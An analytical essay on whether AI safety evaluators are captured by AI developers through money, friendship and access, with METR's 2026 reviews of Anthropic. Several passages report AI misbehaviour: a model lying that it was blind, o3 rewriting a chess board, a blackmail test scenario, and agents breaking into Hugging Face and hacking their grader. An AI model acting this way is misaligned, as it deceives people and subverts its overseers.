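People in the field have a good explanation for much of this closeness. For close to a decade, AI safety had few researchers and little outside interest, so those involved inevitably got to know one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he was choosing people for a new team, it was much easier to consider someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Close ties also help researchers work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Researchers who trust one another can share a half-finished result and hear within hours what is wrong with it. Close relationships are also common in ordinary science, where academics marry each other so often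 that the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place is known as the two-body problem.

This is a strong defence of informal exchange among researchers. It is weaker for hiring, where choosing familiar people is convenient but keeps out those most likely to disagree. In 2023 Krueger listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The defence is weakest for evaluation. Outsiders can later check a research idea that began as a conversation between friends, but they usually can't repeat a test on an unreleased model or inspect a company's internal systems, so they have to rely on the evaluator's independence from the company.

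Several organisations have rules about conflicts of interest, which cover money and romance best. The policy details in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) exclude anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but don't mention people with friends or partners at the company. Apart Research (2025), another safety organisation, requires staff to disclose romantic relationships that could affect hiring or grants. *Request for Feedback*, an older draft policy for the Long Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, proposed barring fund members from decisions about a current or recent partner. It let few other conflicts block a grant and relied mainly on disclosure.

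Friendship and admiration are harder to write rules about. If an evaluation organization excluded everyone with a close friend at a developer, it might have hardly any qualified staff left in the Bay Area. Disclosure is more practical, but a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic still can't tell how far to discount the report, especially if most other qualified evaluators have friends there too.

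## How much of the tie is money?

Kwak proposed cultural capture to explain favours that money didn't seem to explain. The idea is hard to test in AI safety, because the friends and colleagues who might sway a researcher often own shares in a developer, or give away money that came from such shares. Suppose an Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company defends its safety record. She may have absorbed her colleagues' opinions, but her shares alone could explain what she says, because she gets richer if customers and investors believe her.

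Money influences people outside the companies less directly. Donations fund many evaluators, and some of the donors work for developers and hold shares in them. There may soon be few evaluators who have close friends at a developer but no shares in it, no hope of a job there and no donors who want its share price to rise, though they would be the clearest case for Kwak's theory.

### The sums in late 2026

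Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth about $112 billion at that price. The pledges aren't binding. The company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when.

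Two other sources of money are more certain. Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which held about $74 billion in late November. The company also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones, and about half the staff take part. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match would add $53 billion.

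Charities will have to wait for most of this money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some have also chosen donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, holds most of the company's charitable wealth and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated the combined charitable assets of the foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price depends on much besides AI, so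 its staff probably have a weaker version of the same interest.

Evaluators' budgets are small by comparison. METR asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026 (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025). A thousandth of what Anthropic's employees have reportedly pledged, excluding any company contribution, would fund four such lines of work. Anthropic's staff could become the evaluation field's largest funders while giving nearly all their money to other causes.

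### The funding loop

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, the March 2026 forum post that defines capture as losing the ability to publish unwelcome findings, argues that this money will weaken oversight. "Moloch" is the forum's shorthand for a bad outcome that nobody intended. In the post's account, effective altruism ranked AI safety among the most important causes, which drew its members into AI companies. Some of those companies became very valuable and made the members rich. The members now give through funds and advisers that the movement built, and some of their money goes to organisations that evaluate the companies it came from.

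The early links are well documented. Many of Anthropic's staff came from the safety community, and the listing has made a lot of them wealthy. The post gives no example of the last link, but Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses one in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations and none from the companies themselves.

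Transluce may already have a problem by the post's standard, since a report that angered its donors could cost it a third of its income. It does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because no company arranged the gifts and nobody has pointed to a Transluce finding that the gifts softened.

The post predicts that donors will favour organisations whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business, such as evaluators whose results feed into the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Groups that want Anthropic to stop or slow down, such as PauseAI, would get little. The post doesn't predict that donors will give orders, but over several years their choices would make the field friendlier to Anthropic, even if no one in it changed their mind.

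### Do the donors act as a bloc?

According to the post, the weakest step in the argument is inferring from many separate gifts that the field is captured, and I agree.

Anthropic's thousands of employees have different opinions, and the post concedes that some may even fund campaigners for a pause. It argues that employees need only agree enough to shift their overall funding, and expects shared friends, information, advisers and financial interests to produce that agreement.

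The evidence so far is mixed. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined, but still a very small share of Anthropic's staff. Much of the staff's money may also go to malaria nets or animal welfare, which are unrelated to AI oversight.

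Shared advisers are a better reason to expect donors to act as a bloc. Newly rich employees are busy and have little experience of giving away large sums, so many will probably let someone else choose where their money goes. Transformer names four organisations well placed to make those choices: Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. If most donors delegate to these four, a few dozen grantmakers could make a fairly uniform set of grants on behalf of thousands of people with differing opinions.

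A single evaluator can become dependent on its donors even if they don't form a bloc. Transluce relies on the particular people who gave it money, whatever the rest of Anthropic's staff support. A bloc matters more for the wider claim that the whole field will tilt. Nobody can test that claim yet because most of the shares are still locked up, but the post offers predictions for the next five years.

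Other forum users worry more narrowly that people who expect Anthropic money will go easy on Anthropic and be especially hard on OpenAI. An evaluator with that bias could look tough to anyone who read only its reports on OpenAI.

The post also says the loop could break, because governments are spending more on AI safety and foundations with no roots in effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund it. METR is an encouraging example. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But METR also takes money from Longview's pooled funds. The funds' staff choose the recipients, so an Anthropic employee's donation to the funds might still reach METR.

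### Rules on payment and conflicts

METR has one of the strictest rules on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. The rule used to be less strict. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

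METR does accept a significant amount of free use of developers' models, which Barnes listed among the incentives METR is not immune to. No donor can replace this access, since only Anthropic can let METR study Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic can also limit what METR publishes. While METR was working on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

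Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view and generally asks developers to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. A fee from a developer looks worse than a donation, but everyone can see who paid it and what for. An evaluator that refuses fees has to find donors, whose wealth may depend on the same developer.

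Transluce allows both kinds of income and relies on disclosure. It publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees, and says it has not yet carried out a paid evaluation. Staff with a significant financial interest in a developer, including one held through a spouse or dependent, may not evaluate that developer's systems. Transluce also treats the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI, so it would have to report a grant from the foundation as developer money. Its disclosure is weaker for employees, because it counts only donors who worked at a developer when they gave. The published percentages would leave out a donation from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with millions of dollars in shares.

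Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists xAI and Anthropic among its clients on its *Support us* page. In March 2026, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from AI developers' employees.

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set a common standard, AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left a developer or hope to join one. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous four years as relevant.

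Bak-Coleman gives real cases. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR doesn't appear to have hidden the talks, but disclosing them doesn't remove the evaluator's reason to please a possible employer. In another case, OpenAI named Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't by itself rule Goodfire out.

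Bak-Coleman's claim that such evaluations are "clearly captured" goes further than his evidence. His examples show conflicts of interest that the standard allows, but none shows that a conflict changed a conclusion.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might review the company. An evaluator that wants to stay clearly independent may therefore have to refuse some of the largest gifts available, as METR does.

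### Coefficient Giving's exposure

Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made their fortune from Facebook, but Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The grantmaker now expects to handle other people's AI wealth too. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives and, with the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two main channels through which the new money will probably flow. Coefficient Giving also funds scrutiny of developers, through grants such as the one to Redwood Research.

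Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He argued that philanthropy should pay for safeguards because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of AI safety funding, and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

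The transfer addresses the charge of greed but not the whole concern. A non-profit that holds Anthropic shares can pay for more good work when the share price rises, so its leaders still have a reason to hope that Anthropic does well. They may find that motive harder to distrust because it isn't selfish. New funders will also correct few blind spots if they are Anthropic employees who ask Coefficient Giving where to give.

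Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". That is possible, but the refusal alone doesn't prove it, since a grantmaker with no stake in Anthropic might also refuse if it thought a pause unwise or unachievable.

### Political gifts

Anthropic's employees have given money to politicians who want to regulate their employer. They had made 302 campaign donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The two largest recipients were Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's SB 53. An employee who cared only about the value of her shares would be more likely to support opponents of regulation.

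But Anthropic wants stricter rules too. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and says governments should be able to fine developers and block dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). When it made the first of these donations, it said good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. An employee who gives to Bores is therefore agreeing with her employer. Her gift is evidence that she takes the risks seriously, but not that she would judge Anthropic harshly if it deserved it.

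Similar gifts from OpenAI's staff would be more informative, because an employee who gave to Bores would be working against a cause that one of the company's leaders supports. A reader commenting on Transformer's article noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that has spent millions opposing Bores. OpenAI's staff made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seem to work on safety, but Transformer doesn't say how much of that money went to Bores.

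The figures are also relevant to whether Anthropic's donors act together. Transformer reports an average of more than $12,500 per donor, which implies only about 70 donors. The three largest gave roughly a third of the total, and Bores and Wiener together received about a third of it. This small group of politically active employees clearly has favourites, but their donations are weak evidence of how their thousands of colleagues will spend much larger sums.

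### How money and friendship reinforce each other

Kwak thought that sincere belief could make self-interest more comfortable, and charitable pledges may strengthen this effect. An employee who plans to give her shares away may want their price to rise so that she can help more people. One Anthropic employee wrote online that holding shares didn't affect their decisions much, and that being able to direct the money to good causes was worth the conflict of interest. The employee may be right, but people have less reason to suspect their own motives when they plan to give the money away.

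Friendship also influences where money goes. Donors tend to trust people they know, so a safety researcher who becomes rich at Anthropic will probably give to organisations that her friends run. Those organisations can then hire more people from the same circle. When colleagues, friends and grantees all share one outlook, the forum post says, "From the inside, this feels like learning," and in some cases the researcher will in fact be learning.

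Access ties safety researchers to AI developers even when no money is involved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise, including the offer of a "silent exit option" to participating companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

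METR refuses donations from AI developers and their staff, so if its reports turned out to favour Anthropic, friendship and the need for access would be more likely causes than gifts from Anthropic's employees. Job offers would still make it harder to separate money from other motives. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic stands to gain a higher salary and shares, but also admired colleagues and a chance to work on some of the most capable models in the world.

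## Where do safety researchers and developers think alike, and who moved toward whom?

Many safety researchers and leaders of AI developers believe that very capable AI is near and could be catastrophic. Many also think that careful companies should be among those building it, and that testing and company safety frameworks can help control it. It also matters whether researchers held each belief before the developers existed or only after forming ties with them.

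### Is AI near, and is it dangerous?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* describes an older survey in which alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches human abilities across the board, within five years, but wrongly thought that most of their colleagues did. The forecasts are out of date, but they show that a researcher who adopted short timelines to fit in would have been conforming to a view that most colleagues didn't hold.

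Concern about catastrophe is better documented. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how much existential risk came from too little safety research and from AI systems not doing what their operators intended, but only 44 answered. A commenter on the post who had guessed the results in advance found the group more worried than he expected, though he had correctly predicted that staff of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give much higher estimates than everyone else. The institute's staff may have persuaded one another, or the institute may have attracted people who were already the most worried.

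The same ambiguity affects a survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main AI safety ideas, and those who knew least were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, but people who aren't concerned also have less reason to learn them.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Surveys of AI researchers at large, such as one that TIME reported, show that this concern extends well beyond people with ties to developers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023,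 as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Voters who call the risk a priority may not think extinction likely, but they are very unlikely to have got their view from personal ties to developers.

### Frontier companies and testing

Researchers agree less about the companies themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the non-profit FAR AI interviewed people in the field about what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Some said it had encouraged a race between the leading companies by supporting them, while others said it had called for an unhelpful pause in AI development. Several complained that it was insular and had too little independent thought. This lack of consensus is some evidence against the idea that the whole field had absorbed the developers' outlook by 2024.

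The interviewees agreed more about research. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and "black box" evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Developers favour much the same tools. OpenAI wants national requirements for testing and independent assessment, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to develop tests, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). He thinks the industry would probably have to fund the body.

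Some of the agreement comes from joint work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), an agenda for the field, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, FAR AI and several universities. Because Apollo and Anthropic staff both helped to write it, the paper tells an outsider little about whether Apollo's priorities are independent of Anthropic's. But scientists in any small field write such papers together, and the people working on its open problems are best placed to list them.

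### Critics of the shared research agenda

Dan Hendrycks, who blamed Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers for the popularity of interpretability, sets out his scientific case against it in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A modern model fills terabytes of storage, and he doubts that an explanation of its reasoning could be short enough for a person to follow and still cover the rare cases, where dangers often arise.

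He also thinks the results have been poor. Saliency maps are supposed to show which parts of an image a model relied on, but a 2020 paper found that they hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task and found only a partial explanation. DeepMind later found that sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's internal activity into readable features, were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving them lower priority.

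Hendrycks offers no evidence that Anthropic's opinions, rather than the appeal of the research, drew people in. He suggests another cause himself, that mathematically minded researchers like tidy explanations. He also has a stake in the argument, since he recommends a rival approach he has worked on, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many of a model's neurons at once. And developers evidently don't all have the same priorities. DeepMind cut back on a fashionable technique after disappointing results, and the next month Amodei published an essay calling for more interpretability research.

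In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, replies to sceptics in general. He points out that people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. He also lists cases in which interpretability led to better models, starting with an image classifier in 2013.

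Potts concedes a lot on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in finding the cause or fixing it. Potts says he still has no safety success story, and he advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He wrote this for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, the interpretability company in which Anthropic had invested, and the invitation evidently did not stop him from making the sceptics' strongest point.

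#### Scheming models and talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The ape researchers raised such animals almost as their children and collected their most impressive moments. Herb Terrace, who had once hoped that his own chimp, Nim, would interpret for him in the African jungle, reviewed his recordings and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

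Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and exaggerates its results. For example, people often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model. In a study of models that cheated at chess, the researchers' definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might have been just bad moves. But Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.

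The critics attribute part of the problem to the research community. A small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, and they belong to a close-knit group that already expected very powerful AI soon, so they may see the dangers they fear. This bias would make models look more dangerous than they are, whereas one would expect a captured researcher to be lenient. It would still suit a company that wanted to frighten governments, as David Sacks alleges. The critics work at Britain's AI Security Institute, so they belong to the same field.

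Some of the papers contain a partial defence. One described its single example as an "existence proof" and made no claim about how common the behaviour was. Apollo Research warned that its note on models recognising when they are being tested was less rigorous than its published papers, but thought other evaluators needed the results quickly. Summerfield and colleagues also praise the field for releasing its data and code, and they don't dismiss the risk.

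Critics objected that researchers had contrived scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, such as a story in which blackmail was the only way for a model to reach its goal. This objection was partly answered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The break-in doesn't settle whether the agents were scheming in the full sense, but it is now hard to say that the field was worrying about an artefact of its own experiments.

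#### A culture that reproduces itself

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain how the AI safety community passes on its beliefs. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads forum papers about making the models safer. The developer doesn't have to persuade her, because the community that shaped her beliefs also led her to the job.

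This is closer to selection than to capture, though it could make capture harder to notice. If most of the people a researcher trusts reached their beliefs by the same route, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ahmed and colleagues also note that money sped up the process in 2022, when the Future Fund of cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the community's projects before his exchange went bankrupt.

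As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, disclose the results of attempts to break their systems and let others verify their claims. Outsiders could then check the community's work even if it stayed as close-knit as it is. This would help with most published experiments but much less with tests on unreleased models.

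#### Company and university research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what companies and universities study. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to identify 1,178 about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Universities had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias, such as whether models treat people differently by race or income.

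They also searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with risks in actual use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers containing these terms made up 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. Since academics mostly neglected these subjects too, the results suggest that working for a company explains little of the neglect. The measure is rough, because a paper can deal with a risk without using one of the chosen words in its title or abstract.

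Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that focuses on unlikely catastrophes, but their counts can't separate the two. An OpenAI employee might study alignment because she fears extinction, because her managers like the subject, or because, unlike academics, she has access to models before release. The sample also leaves out non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, so it can't show whether outside evaluators' interests follow the companies'.

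Other signs of commercial pressure are more direct. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives companies another reason to pay for it. Its review of company papers could not include work the companies kept private. If companies withhold embarrassing studies, a count of published papers will make their priorities look more like outsiders' priorities than they are.

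### Which beliefs came first?

The fear of catastrophe is much older than the developers, and it passed from writers to the companies. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. Yudkowsky founded his institute around 2000, and in 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that is told to make paperclips and pursues that goal at humanity's expense. OpenAI followed in 2015, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the same "doomer" writings inspired Sam Altman to found it.

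The research agenda has a more mixed origin. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and says that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list that Amodei co-wrote, turned their philosophical concerns into technical questions. One of its problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. People who would later lead AI developers were therefore already helping to decide what safety researchers should study.

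It is harder to tell who moved toward whom on the belief that very capable AI is near. Researchers expect it sooner than they did before they formed close ties with developers, but AI has also improved enormously in that time. Anyone who updated on the models' performance would have moved in the same direction as the companies, even without ties to them.

Confidence in company frameworks came later. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, and nobody could test frontier models before they existed. As Yew and Judge argue, such policies and tests suit developers to the extent that they replace binding law. But they also suit anyone who wants to measure a danger before deciding how to respond, so the timing alone is weak evidence that researchers moved toward developers.

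Of the beliefs that safety researchers and developers share, the one most likely to have come from their ties is that careful companies should build frontier AI. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while a company that builds it carefully and still makes money can push its competitors into a "race to the top" on safety. This argument justifies the company's existence. A safety researcher who accepts it can also feel reassured that taking a well-paid job there is the responsible choice, and her friends outside the company have a reason to approve.

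The argument is still a serious one, and it depends on whether a careful company improves its rivals' conduct enough to outweigh how much it speeds up the race. That is about as hard to check as any claim in the field, because nobody can observe how the past few years would have gone without Anthropic. Kwak expected people to rely on trust when a claim was hard to check.

The order of events doesn't clearly point to capture. Transformer reports that people who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit were already joining organisations such as DeepMind in the early 2010s. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a safety-minded company, so they presumably believed in the idea before they had a stake in that company. It is unclear whether capture influenced researchers who came to support the idea afterwards. The 2024 interviews show that some researchers never did, but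 surveys of the same people before and after they formed ties with a developer would be much better evidence.

### Developers call for a slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The leading developers did not pause. Three and a half years later, several of their leaders endorsed a milder version of the idea, all on the same day.

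On the morning of 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed by early afternoon, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. OpenAI had said days earlier that it would support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

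The agreement had limits. Altman said pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. Amodei also ruled out a halt to training. Huamani reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought each company should ensure the safety of its own models, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had also seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a swarm of misaligned agents could do, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He does not say that the campaigners of 2023 persuaded him. He still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of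 stronger models from the weak ones they had, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

If this account is accurate, Amodei changed his position because of new evidence, but he interpreted it using ideas from the older writers. His first reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a danger that Yudkowsky's early writings made familiar to the field. Even if the campaigners lost the argument about 2023, they may have shaped what Amodei regarded as a warning sign.

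There were also strategic reasons to speak up. The American midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were looking for ways to crack down on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

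A company would also lose much less by slowing down with its competitors than by slowing down alone. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the proposal was another attempt at regulatory capture or an election stunt. Their response would be useful but inconclusive evidence of their motives. A leading company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might still refuse to go first because it feared that less careful competitors would overtake it. Amodei makes this argument about China, and says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows.

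Persuasion and strategy probably both played a part. Political pressure explains the timing well, and the limits on what the leaders offered fit their commercial interests. But strategy doesn't explain everything they said. Altman announced that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which delayed a large financial gain, although a company may have several reasons to postpone a listing. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI has made the same commitment.

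Under Amodei's plan, evaluators from organisations such as METR would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would check the training process as well as finished models. Outsiders had been asking for this kind of access. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, the industry Kwak studied, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee.

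## Where have safety researchers opposed developers?

Safety researchers have publicly disagreed with developers many times since 2024. METR, for example, began working inside Anthropic a month before Amodei proposed that every leading developer admit outside evaluators, and in November 2026 it used what it had learned there to challenge one of the company's public statements. Some of these disagreements took much more independence than others. Criticism is harder to dismiss if the speaker risks losing money, a job or access by making it. It also matters whether the critic objected to the core of the developer's business, building ever more capable models, or to something the developer could easily fix. A company also has little trouble tolerating critics who never force it to change anything.

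### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in regular Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report about the risk that AI would speed up the development of still more capable AI, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

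The next dispute was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

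METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

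METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR therefore accused Anthropic of understating how fast it was moving, but did not say that Anthropic should have stopped.

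METR published a longer assessment of the acceleration on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked inside the company and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave them free tokens (units of model use), which they used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

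Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

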